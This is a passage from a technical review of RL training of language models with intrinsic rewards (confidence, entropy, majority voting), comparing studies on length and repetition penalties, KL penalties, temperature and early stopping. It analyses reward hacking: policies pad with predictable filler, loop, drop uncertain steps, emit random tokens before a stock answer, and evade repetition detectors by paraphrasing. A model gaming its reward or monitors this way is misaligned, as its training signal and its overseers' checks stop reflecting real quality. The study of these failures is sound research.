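| Instruct, average log-probability | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | collapsed |

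The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start, but it took longer to collapse under both entropy-related rewards. Instruction tuning therefore seems to delay the sudden shortening without preventing it, at least in this pair of models. Self-certainty never caused a sudden collapse in either model.

The base model's early gain came almost entirely from formatting. Before training, 67 of its answers to about 500 problems had the wrong format, and 31 of those were otherwise correct. By step 20, only three had the wrong format, while the total number of correct answers had slipped from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was 261. (Zhang and colleagues give 235, but their own breakdown shows that they swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

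The paper attributes the better formatting to shorter completions, which leave room for the final answer before the token limit. Its examples fit this explanation but come from another model, Qwen3-1.7B. Before training, when asked how far a regular pentagon must turn to coincide with its original position, this model alternates between 72 and 360 degrees for over 2,600 tokens and reaches the limit. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it does a brief check and answers 72.

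After 80 steps, the same model gets a polynomial remainder wrong because it adds up five terms incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues present this as overconfidence. The model may have made the mistake because it checked its work less, but it isn't clear that it jumped to a conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but the long, self-questioning answers in their paper suggest that at least the smaller one had already been trained to reason. Words such as "wait" and "but" were also about eight times as frequent in both models as in Qwen2.5-3B. During training on self-certainty, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. In Qwen3-4B it fell to 0.044 within 20 steps and then stayed about level, while accuracy on MATH500 kept falling until step 60. The loss of these words therefore can't explain all of the decline in accuracy.

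To test whether starting entropy explains the difference between base and instruction-tuned models, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of the two and trained the mixtures with self-certainty. Models with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.436 and 0.377 improved little or not at all. None of the other studies comes as close to varying a model's starting point gradually. But blending changes formatting skill along with entropy, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than length. Whether base or instruction-tuned models are more prone to length inflation remains a guess, especially since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote more under self-certainty and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote less.

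### Model size

Jin and colleagues repeated their code experiments on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for 105 steps. Completions shortened under all four confidence rewards on both models. The 7B model closely matched the 1.5B model, with steadily shorter completions and a sharp rise in repetition. Self-certainty and token entropy gave Qwen3-4B longer completions and better scores than the other two rewards did. Both beat the correctness reward on LiveCodeBench v5, where token entropy reached 37.3% and self-certainty scored higher.

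They conclude that confidence rewards can work once a model has enough capacity. The 7B model doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it is larger than Qwen3-4B but did worse with confidence rewards than with the correctness reward. The models differ in size, family and earlier training, and any of these could explain why Qwen3-4B held up better.

Results on model size also conflict in other studies. When Wen and colleagues trained without the length correction, they saw less damage in their 7B model than in their 3B model, but the two had different training schedules. He and colleagues found the opposite pattern with majority voting. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B Llama-based model lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8B counterpart. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards, but this is as speculative as the opposite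 claim. None of these comparisons shows that size determines whether completions grow or shrink.

### The token limit

Completions in the code experiments shrank first, and lack of room to grow was not the main cause. The model started at 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192, but when Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, all four confidence rewards still led to short, overconfident completions within 105 steps. This comparison is fairly direct, but the runs were too short to show whether completions would later have grown toward the higher limit.

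The token limit at test time can affect how harmful shorter answers appear. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME 2025. After 80 steps of training on token entropy, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME. Shorter answers would help most where the model had been running out of space, and hurt most where it needed long reasoning and had room for it. The limit may not be the only reason for the difference, though, because the AIME problems are harder and the drop amounts to only about five problems.

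## Penalties on length and repetition

Developers can discourage padding by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a completion is too long or repeats itself. Such penalties are common in training with known answers, where the correctness reward keeps the policy from dropping its reasoning to shorten its output. Without known answers, nothing offsets a length penalty once the padding is gone, so a penalty meant to stop length inflation can cause short-response collapse.

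### Four forms of length penalty

Let $T$ be the length of a completion, $T_{\max}$ the token limit, $L$ a target length, $B$ the width of a buffer below the limit, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{On every token:}\quad & -\lambda\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}\\
\text{Beyond a target:}\quad & -\lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\;T-L)}{T_{\max}}\\
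\text{Near the limit:}\quad & -\frac{\max\big(0,\;T-(T_{\max}-B)\big)}{B}\\
\text{On correct answers only:}\quad & -\lambda\,c\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}
\end{aligned}
$$

A penalty on every token favors shorter completions however short they already are. If the penalty is the only term in the reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels both $\lambda$ and $T_{\max}$, so four completions of 400, 410, 420 and 430 tokens get the same advantages as four of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000.

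A penalty on length above a target doesn't affect shorter completions, but someone has to choose the target. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) computes the target on a small validation set and lowers the reward for summaries that are either too long or too short. The reward is $\exp(-|L-T|/L)$, where $L$ is the target and $T$ is the summary's length. It is 1 at the target and 0.37 at twice the target, but an empty summary also gets 0.37. A shared target makes sense for summaries but less so for mathematics, where one problem may need two lines and another two pages.

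*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that penalises length only near the limit. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, a completion of 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses 0.5, and one of 20,480 loses 1. Before the penalty, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so even the longest correct answer scores 0, which is higher than any wrong answer.

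DAPO first left truncated completions out of the loss, because a completion can reach the length limit even when its reasoning is sound. It added its changes to GRPO one at a time on Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36% with this filter, to 38% with a looser clipping rule, and to 41% with the gradual penalty. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the last gain amounts to about one problem.

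Neither the filter nor the gradual penalty fully solves the problem of truncated loops under an entropy reward. In the earlier group of three correct completions and one loop, the filter would remove the loop's own advantage of +1.73. But if the loop still counted toward the group mean, the three correct completions would each keep an advantage of −0.58. The gradual penalty would reverse the ranking, since the loop would score −1.1 and the others −0.5, but a loop that ended at 16,384 tokens would receive no penalty.

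### Why the penalty for correct answers needs labels

If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, wrong answers earn no extra reward for being short. The table compares a length penalty used alone with a correctness reward that subtracts $0.2\,T/2000$ from correct answers only.

| Completion | Advantage, length penalty alone | Advantage, correctness reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 500 tokens | +1.10 | −1.00 |
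| Wrong, 600 tokens | +0.88 | −1.00 |
| Correct, 1,400 tokens | −0.88 | +1.01 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | −1.10 | +0.99 |

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) adds a second condition, applying the penalty to a question only when the policy's current accuracy on it exceeds its past accuracy. It also caps the deduction at 0.9 so that a long correct answer does not score below a wrong one.

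Both conditions require known answers. Without them, a developer could penalise length only in completions that match the majority answer, which would work where the majority is right. In the 17 × 6 example, this penalty would teach the policy to reach the wrong answer, 112, in fewer tokens. Confidence is a worse substitute for known answers, because padding and omitting uncertain steps can both raise it.

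### Training on length alone

*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* reports experiments in which a penalty was the entire reward. The researchers trained four models on the DAPO problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, 16 completions per problem and no KL penalty. One reward was the length penalty $-T/T_{\max}$. The other was the negative sum of token entropies, which also penalises length but adds little penalty for predictable tokens.

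They looked for what they call truncation avoidance, in which fewer completions hit the length limit while accuracy holds steady or improves. Policy collapse is the plunge in accuracy that follows when training continues. The table gives AIME 2024 results at the start of each run and at its peak accuracy.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens | Truncated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Length | 1.3 → 42.9 | 4,092 → 3,073 | 98.3 → 47.1 |
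| Qwen3-8B | Summed entropy | 1.3 → 34.2 | 4,092 → 3,344 | 98.3 → 58.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Length | 1.7 → 25.0 | 4,077 → 3,208 | 97.1 → 56.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Summed entropy | 1.7 → 21.7 | 4,077 → 3,511 | 97.1 → 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Length | 13.8 → 21.7 | 3,931 → 3,775 | 84.2 → 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Summed entropy | 13.8 → 15.8 | 3,931 → 3,903 | 84.2 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Length | 4.6 → 7.5 | 2,063 → 1,830 | 32.5 → 24.2 |
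| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Summed entropy | 5.0 → 7.1 | 2,177 → 1,910 | 37.5 → 30.0 |

The large gains come from models whose responses the token limit had been cutting off. Qwen3-8B solved 63.3% of AIME 2026 problems with a 32,000-token limit but only 9.2% with a 4,000-token limit. Training on length raised the second figure to 36.7%, recovering some of the accuracy lost to the shorter limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had less to recover, and its gain under the length penalty was seven more correct solutions out of 240.

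Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 63.1% with the length penalty, slightly above the 62.6% it reached with a correctness reward. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 44.7% with the length penalty, below its 47.4% with the correctness reward. The researchers picked the best saved model from each run by its accuracy on AIME 2024, so they needed known answers to decide when to stop, though not to compute the reward.

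Training past the peak destroyed the models. In a separate run with a 16,000-token limit, the researchers applied the length penalty to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose completions also became shorter in the code experiments.

| Step | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 11,310 |
| 30 | 30.2 | 10,317 |
| 65 | 25.5 | 8,015 |
| 80 | 20.9 | 6,409 |
| 85 | 18.0 | 4,195 |
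| 90 | 8.3 | 954 |
| 115 | 0.6 | 38 |
| 125 | 0.0 | 0 |

Over the first 65 steps, the policy cut almost 30% of its text without losing accuracy. But the reward, $-T/T_{\max}$, is highest when the completion is empty, at zero, so the policy kept shortening its text and was producing empty completions by step 125.

Stronger models generally lasted longer, although the two Qwen3 models peaked within five steps of each other. Changing how the loss weights long and short completions did not prevent collapse either. When every token in the batch had equal weight, Qwen3-8B rose to 38.8% by step 165 and fell to 0.4% ten steps later.

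In one control, the researchers shuffled the penalties among the completions in a batch, so that a completion's reward no longer depended on its own length. Accuracy still rose for a while before collapsing, so the early gain can't come entirely from rewarding short completions. Clipping or some other part of the optimiser may contribute, as it can under random rewards.

### Adding a length penalty to a confidence reward

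A developer who wants to stop padding would more likely add a length penalty to a confidence reward than use it alone. Suppose a policy can pad a completion of $T_0$ tokens, with average entropy $h_0$, using filler of lower entropy $h$. If the reward is negative average entropy minus $\lambda T/T_{\max}$, then a completion padded to $T$ tokens earns

$$r(T) = -h - \frac{T_0\,(h_0-h)}{T} - \lambda\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

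The second term shrinks as filler dilutes the original text, and the third grows with each token. The reward is highest at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{T_0\,(h_0-h)\,T_{\max}}{\lambda}}$$

if that is longer than the original text. For the earlier completion of 200 tokens at 0.6 nats, with filler at 0.05 nats and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the best length is about 2,120 tokens at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 670 at $\lambda = 1$. Padding stops paying only when $\lambda$ reaches about 11.3.

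At that strength, the penalty overcorrects. Cutting the unpadded completion in half without changing its average entropy raises the reward by 0.28, as much as 200 tokens of filler would add with no penalty. The policy can then raise its reward by deleting any reasoning of average predictability, and raise it even more by deleting the uncertain steps.

A fixed length penalty can also be too weak at the start of a run and too strong at the end, because differences in average entropy may shrink during training. Suppose the responses in a group differ in length by 100 tokens, which changes the penalty by 0.024 nats at $\lambda = 1$. Early on, when average entropies differ by 0.1 nats, the penalty is a small correction. If those differences later shrink to 0.001 nats, length alone determines the ranking.

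A penalty that applies only above a target length would not reward making completions shorter than the target. But the confidence reward would still favour removing uncertain steps, which is how completions shrank in the code experiments without any length penalty.

### Penalising the repeated tokens

A repetition penalty is more selective than a length penalty because it penalizes only repeated text. Yeo, Tong and colleagues introduced one in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) after a policy started exploiting a reward that depended on length. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and then trained it with PPO on the 7,500 MATH problems. Every run included a correctness reward, based on checking each answer against the known solution.

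With a plain reward of 1 for correct answers, completions grew until many exceeded the context window, and accuracy fell. The researchers replaced it with a reward that follows a cosine curve between two values, $r_0$ at length zero and $r_L$ at the limit:

$$r = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

The printed version swaps the two values. For correct answers, the reward falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. Completions that hit the length limit get −10. The rising reward for wrong answers was meant to encourage the model to reason at greater length about problems it could not yet solve.

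This stabilised length at first. With more training, the policy lengthened its completions on hard questions by repeating itself, because a long wrong answer scored better than a short one. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches.

The penalty scans each completion from left to right and keeps a set of all the 40-token runs seen so far. If the current run is already in the set, each of its 40 tokens gets a reward of −0.05. A token that falls in several repeated runs is penalized only once.

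PPO can use rewards at individual tokens, and a discount factor $\gamma$ controls how far back their influence reaches. A penalty $k$ tokens ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop of 1,000 penalised tokens contributes about −5 at its first token, −1.8 a hundred tokens earlier, and almost nothing a thousand tokens earlier. Without discounting, the same loop would contribute −50 to every token before it, including sound reasoning, and would far outweigh a correctness reward of at most 2.

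Yeo and colleagues argue that this locality helps by showing the model where it went wrong, but their measurements only partly support this. The table gives accuracy in percent, with no discount on the correctness reward.

| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
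| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

A mild discount did best on three of the four tests, but the stronger discount used in the main comparison did worse than no discount on three. In that comparison, the Llama model was trained once with the penalty and once without it. The penalty gave shorter completions and better test results.

They also noticed that the policy needed a stronger penalty when its training accuracy was low. This follows from the reward, since most completions can gain by getting longer when most answers are wrong, which increases the pressure to repeat. A developer without known answers could not measure accuracy and would have to set the penalty's strength some other way.

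Applying this method to INTUITOR or VIGOR would require computing separate advantages for the repeated tokens, not just adding a term to the reward. GRPO with one reward per completion applies a repetition penalty to every token, so it penalizes the derivation before a loop as much as the loop itself.

### Multiplying and adding repetition penalties

Two recipes from 2026 combine a repetition penalty with known answers in different ways. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Logics-STEM*, multiply. Alongside the correctness reward, they give each completion a length reward

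$$r_{\text{len}} = s \cdot \rho$$

where $s$ is 1 for every correct answer and rises from 0 to 1 with length for wrong ones. The factor $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as more n-grams repeat. They reward long wrong answers because they found that longer reasoning often lets a model correct itself.

Multiplying by $\rho$ can shrink this bonus but never make it negative. A wrong answer that reaches the maximum length through heavy repetition, with $\rho = 0.2$, still earns 0.2, while a short wrong answer without repetition earns nothing. The policy can therefore still gain by looping, though less than by writing something new.

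Gurgurov and colleagues instead add their penalty to the other reward terms. Its weight is 0.3, compared with 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for reasoning in the right language and 0.1 for format. The score from their three detectors runs from −1 to 0, so severe repetition lowers the reward by up to 0.3 whether or not the answer is right. Counting only accuracy and repetition, a correct answer with the full penalty (0.7) still scores higher than a wrong answer with no penalty (0). If accuracy were unavailable, the weight would matter much more, because the penalty would be balanced only against confidence, language and format.

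The models regained much of the accuracy they had lost in earlier fine-tuning. But the training changed several rewards at once, so the result doesn't show how much the repetition penalty contributed.

### Length terms on subjective tasks

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the opposite problem in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give yes-or-no verdicts on material from Netflix, such as whether a query was sensitive, and rewarded agreement with human labels. Under ordinary GRPO, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. They tried to restore the reasoning with three length terms, where $r_{\text{base}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

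The first was a bonus that kept growing with length. The second was

$$r = r_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\min(0,\;T-L)$$

which penalises completions shorter than the target. (They describe it as a guard against endless text, but the formula has no penalty above the target.) The third paid a bonus of $\lambda T$ only if the verdict was correct and the completion was shorter than the target. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", on two of the tasks.

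| Training | Query sensitivity | Tokens | Response quality | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| GRPO | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Growing length bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below the target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Bonus for correct verdicts only | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

The model wrote nonsense up to the limit with the growing bonus, and wrote coherent filler before guessing with the penalty below the target. The outputs in the last two rows are almost the same length, so length alone cannot explain the difference in quality.

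The first two rewards also included the human labels, but their length terms still failed because wrong verdicts could earn them. Every length term in an intrinsic reward has this weakness. Yeo and colleagues found that even with a correctness check and a repetition penalty, completions grew explosively when the reward for correct answers rose with length up to the token limit. Dong and colleagues avoided this by ending the bonus at the target.

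### A repetition reward without labels

Few studies have directly tested these penalties in training without known answers. He et al. tuned four settings for each of their five intrinsic rewards, but none of the settings was a penalty on length or repetition. In their survey of related work, they mention repetition penalties in R-Zero, a system in which one model sets problems for another. Those penalties are meant to keep the problems varied, not to prevent loops in the solutions.

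The closest test is Cai, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRA*, who used variety of wording as the whole reward. Let $f(v)$ be the share of the counted text made up by token $v$, and $N$ the number of tokens counted. The reward is

$$r = \frac{-\sum_v f(v)\log f(v)}{\log N}$$

The numerator has the same form as next-token entropy, but it is calculated from the finished text rather than the model's predictions. If each word is one token, "the sum is 4" scores 1.0 when written once, 0.56 when written three times and 0.38 when written ten times.

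Any long text reuses common words, so this reward also favours short answers. An answer made of eight different tokens gets a perfect score. The prompt counts as part of the text, which weakens the effect, but nothing else in the reward encourages the model to keep reasoning.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on 1,000 mathematics problems, once in English and once in Chinese. Completions became 38–40% shorter on the English tests and 50–54% shorter on the Chinese ones. Average accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less.

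The result is encouraging because the reward contained no correctness signal. But the models already scored about 94% or more on five of the six tests, and none of the six was a competition as hard as AIME. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters and kept a KL penalty, and both choices may have delayed a collapse. The runs that rewarded only length collapsed within 200 steps, but they used different problems and no KL penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence about which reward is safer.

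The reward may exempt some of the repetition it is meant to penalize. To protect important text, it ignores the fifth of tokens with the highest importance scores. A token's score is the sum of its log-probability and a measure of how much later tokens attend to it. Repeated tokens have high log-probabilities, so they may be among the first to be exempted. A long loop would still be penalized in part, because it would not fit within the exempt fifth.

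Neither this experiment nor the one on length alone combined a penalty with a confidence or gradient reward. There seems to be no published run that adds a length or repetition penalty to INTUITOR, RENT or VIGOR and trains long enough to see whether it prevents collapse. (VIGOR's $\sqrt{T}$ factor offsets the effect of averaging and is not a charge for extra text.)

### How padding escapes a penalty

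If some padded completions avoid a penalty by chance, they score higher than those that do not, and GRPO makes them more common. A policy can therefore learn to avoid the penalty without planning to. The table shows which kinds of text three penalties would apply to.

| Added text | Repeated runs of 40 tokens | Short loops and frequent tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-token phrase, back to back | After 11 copies | Yes | Yes |
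| A 20-token sentence, back to back | After 3 copies | Usually not | Yes |
| The same sentence with a new number each time | No | Usually not | Yes |
| A finished check in new words | No | No | Yes |
| A step the solution needs | No | No | Yes |

The column for short loops and frequent tokens describes the detectors of Gurgurov and colleagues, whose window for back-to-back loops is at most five tokens. A 20-token loop is too long for that window, and the test for frequent tokens also misses it unless some token occurs at least four times in the sentence. The 40-token method catches longer loops because it compares text across the whole completion, but it misses loops in which a number changes with each copy.

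Shortening the runs would penalize more padding but also more useful text, such as the earlier solution to the coin puzzle. With runs of 40 tokens, that solution would probably avoid the penalty because its numbers change, but so would a pointless numbered loop.

Only the length penalty penalizes paraphrased padding, but it also penalizes every necessary step. Adding a repetition penalty would not fix this, because both penalties are lowest for very short completions. In the code experiments, completions became shorter and more repetitive. A length penalty would have encouraged even shorter completions, and a repetition penalty would at best have produced short answers with less repetition.

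### Stopping a run instead of changing its reward

A developer can also use these measurements to decide when to stop training, without putting them in the reward. For example, a program could stop training when more than a tenth of completions hit the length limit or the repetition rate doubles, then return to an earlier saved model. Stopping this way doesn't change any completion's advantage, so training does not favour completions that evade the detector.

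A measure is less useful as a warning once it becomes part of the reward. If a policy is penalized for repeated runs of 40 tokens, a low count may mean that the policy has stopped padding or that it now pads with paraphrases. Monitoring a different measure, such as compression or the truncation rate, would help distinguish the two, though compression can miss paraphrases because they compress poorly, as text without padding does.

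Monitoring has to be frequent because the final decline can be fast. In the 16,000-token run with the length penalty, mean completion length fell from 4,195 to 954 tokens between two checks five steps apart. A rule that stopped training when the mean fell below 7,000 tokens would have ended the run at step 75, with accuracy at 23.8%, close to its starting value. But nobody could have known the right threshold in advance, because the first 3,000 tokens of shortening did no harm.

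More elaborate measures may not give earlier warning of collapse. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* tracked the range of entropy patterns in each model's completions. In most runs this range expanded sharply as accuracy dropped, and in the others it expanded afterwards. The paper describes the measure as a way to analyse a collapse in retrospect.

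## Changes to the training set-up and the reward source

Developers can also try to prevent collapse without penalising length or repetition. They can keep the policy closer to its starting point, stop training early, use fewer problems, or replace the confidence score with another reward.

### The KL penalty

Jin and colleagues repeated their code experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a KL penalty of 0.005. The table gives final accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, with final length in tokens in brackets.

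| Reward | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% (607) | 13.0% (1,460) |
| Token entropy | 13.9% (8,100) | 12.7% (1,038) |
| Average log-probability | 13.9% (8,000) | 14.2% (1,170) |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% (8,180) | 14.1% (1,170) |

They conclude that under token entropy the penalty made responses collapse to short lengths instead of the maximum length, without improving accuracy. They report 14.2% as the best final accuracy of any setting they tried under average log-probability. They also report 14.1% as the best under probability disparity, although their run with three passes per batch ended at 14.2%. On the 279-problem benchmark, the gains of 0.3 and 0.8 points amount to about one and two problems.

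The penalty may not have changed the direction of the collapse. Without it, completions apparently also shrank first and reached the token limit only around step 150. The only penalised run with a stated endpoint, for self-certainty, stopped at step 80. If the other three penalised runs were about as short, they ended before completions could grow again. The comparison for self-certainty is uneven, because the run without the penalty continued to step 200.

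On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the penalty slowed the loss of length and entropy under all four rewards but barely improved final accuracy. He and colleagues found similar results in mathematics. With majority voting, a penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made the results more variable. It made little difference with the other rewards they tested, except that training on self-certainty no longer collapsed. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pull the policy in opposite directions and make it oscillate. A simpler explanation for the small effect is that a penalty of 0.005 is too weak to outweigh the reward, which follows from the formula for the optimal policy.

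### Sampling temperature and batch size

A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so it should keep completions more varied. In the code experiments, though, a temperature of 1.2 led to worse final accuracy than 0.8 under every confidence reward.

| Reward | Peak at 0.8 (%) | Peak at 1.2 (%) | Final at 0.8 (%) | Final at 1.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
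| Token entropy | 15.9 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Average log-probability | 15.2 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Probability disparity | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Completions were short by the end of all eight runs, but Jin and colleagues still recommend combining a high temperature with early stopping. The peaks give this advice little support, since a temperature of 1.2 had the higher peak under two rewards, the lower peak under one and the same peak under the fourth.

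He et al. found that a temperature of 1.2 considerably delayed collapse when the reward was token entropy, average log-probability or whole-sequence probability. With self-certainty as the reward, 1.2 kept entropy high but lowered accuracy, and 1.0 worked better. Majority voting also lasted longer at 1.2 but reached a lower peak. At 0.6 and 0.8, the accuracy of the majority answers became unstable.

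The two studies may disagree because their models failed in different ways. In the earlier example of a 20-token loop with a probability of 0.99 per token, the model completes another copy 82% of the time at a temperature of 1. If each token has one alternative, that figure rises to 94% at 0.8 and falls to 65% at 1.2. A higher temperature therefore breaks loops before training can reinforce them, which would help with the repetition that He and colleagues saw under the two entropy rewards. It would not stop a policy from dropping uncertain steps, which is how completions shrank in the code experiments. But this doesn't explain why a temperature of 1.2 also delayed collapse under whole-sequence probability, where completions got shorter.

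Splitting a batch into fewer, larger updates delayed collapse under most of the rewards that He and colleagues tested. The exception was again self-certainty, where the change had little effect.

### Stopping early

If accuracy rises before it falls, a developer can use the checkpoint from the peak. The default code runs peaked between steps 30 and 50, at 15.0–16.6%, compared with 15.4% for the correctness reward at step 100. Stopping at the peak would have given similar accuracy without using test cases in training. These peaks somewhat overstate accuracy, because each is the highest point of a noisy curve measured on the test problems.

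In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) recommend using a small validation set with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the DAPO problems, and accuracy on other competition problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps. When accuracy collapsed, the voting reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, and a program can compute both without known answers. But the jump coincided with the collapse, so a developer who saw it would know to go back to an earlier saved model, but not exactly which one.

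### Switching to a correctness reward

Training on confidence could also serve as a warm-up that reduces the need for test cases. Jin and colleagues trained each of several models from their confidence runs for 40 more steps, using GRPO with a correctness reward. The table gives the resulting accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5.

| Reward used first | Switch at step 50 (%) | Switch at step 105 (%) |
|---|---|---|
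| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Probability disparity | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Average log-probability | 14.3 | 13.9, then 12.9 |

Training with the correctness reward from the start gave 15.4%. Switching from self-certainty at step 80 gave 12.5%.

Their conclusion that GRPO cannot repair a collapsed model holds for self-certainty. After training on token entropy or probability disparity, however, the delay lowered accuracy by only 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively, or about one problem each. Accuracy was still recovering in both cases, and after probability disparity completions were slowly getting longer again.

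The paper attributes the failures to a loss of entropy, which leaves too little variety among completions for GRPO to learn from. But at step 105 the average negative log-probability was about 0.14 for the model trained on self-certainty and 0.13 for those trained on token entropy and probability disparity. By this measure, the models that recovered had lost about as much variety as the one that did not recover. Only the model trained on average log-probability had a clearly lower value, at 0.08.

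It is also unclear how much training with correctness rewards the warm-up saved. The best combined runs used those rewards for 40 steps instead of about 100 and finished 0.3 points behind. The paper does not report the comparison needed to settle this, which is the untrained model's score after 40 steps of GRPO.

### Small sets of problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on subsets of the DAPO problems. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so a run on a 32-problem subset used each problem 600 times. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The result held for three random subsets each of 32, 128 and 512 problems.

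In a harsher test, they trained on 32 problems for which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answers in training were all wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They suggest that the model memorises a few answers through small, local changes that don't affect its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems, about half the value with 512.

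The voting reward may be a simpler explanation, since it stops changing the policy once all the answers agree. With 32 problems, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, so most of the 600 steps may have changed the policy very little. A small set of problems would not make a confidence reward stop changing the policy in this way.

A comparison of four training sets, ranging from roughly 8,000 to 56,000 problems, is less informative. The two largest sets led to clear declines and the smaller two did not, but each run made one pass through its data, so the largest set also allowed about seven times as many updates as the smallest.

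### Training on the test questions

In test-time training, a developer trains the model on the questions it has to solve, without their answers, so the training set is naturally small. He et al. did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using majority voting as the reward. Accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024, and they call test-time training a safe use of intrinsic rewards.

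Jin and colleagues are less optimistic. They trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5 with the four confidence rewards, and completions collapsed in length around step 70, later than in their main runs. Accuracy under self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%, while token entropy held at about 14%. Under probability disparity the repetition ratio reached 0.18, compared with less than 0.05 under the other rewards. (They say they made three passes through the problems, which would take about 13 steps at their usual batch size, but their curves run to step 136.)

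These findings are compatible because the studies used different rewards, and 279 problems falls between the sizes that were stable and those that were unstable in the voting experiments. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that the reward matters. They used INTUITOR to train Qwen3-1.7B on the questions from five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 45.4% midway, then fell back to 42.7% by step 40. Test-time training with some intrinsic rewards can therefore lose its gains even in a short run.

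### Rewards for agreement

A majority-vote reward removes the direct incentive to write predictable text, because two completions with the same final answer earn the same reward, however long or repetitive their reasoning is. TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning) and SRT (Self-Rewarded Training, from Shafayat and colleagues) both use this reward.

In the SRT experiments, the model sampled 32 completions for each of 16 problems per step, with a KL penalty of 0.001. After training on the MATH problems or on 919 older AIME problems, it did about as well on new competition problems as a model trained on known answers. Trained on the DAPO problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of a model trained on known answers, then collapsed. It also collapsed when trained on MATH for more than two passes.

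After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This policy gets the highest possible reward because its completions always agree. This behavior also fits Ding's account, in which updates on different problems push the shared parameters toward one answer.

This is a different failure from looping. The vote covers only the final answer, so once the stock answer wins every time, the reward does not favour sensible text before it. Random tokens have few repeated n-grams and high entropy, so a developer who watched only for repetition or falling entropy would miss the problem. It did show up in the voting reward and the KL divergence.

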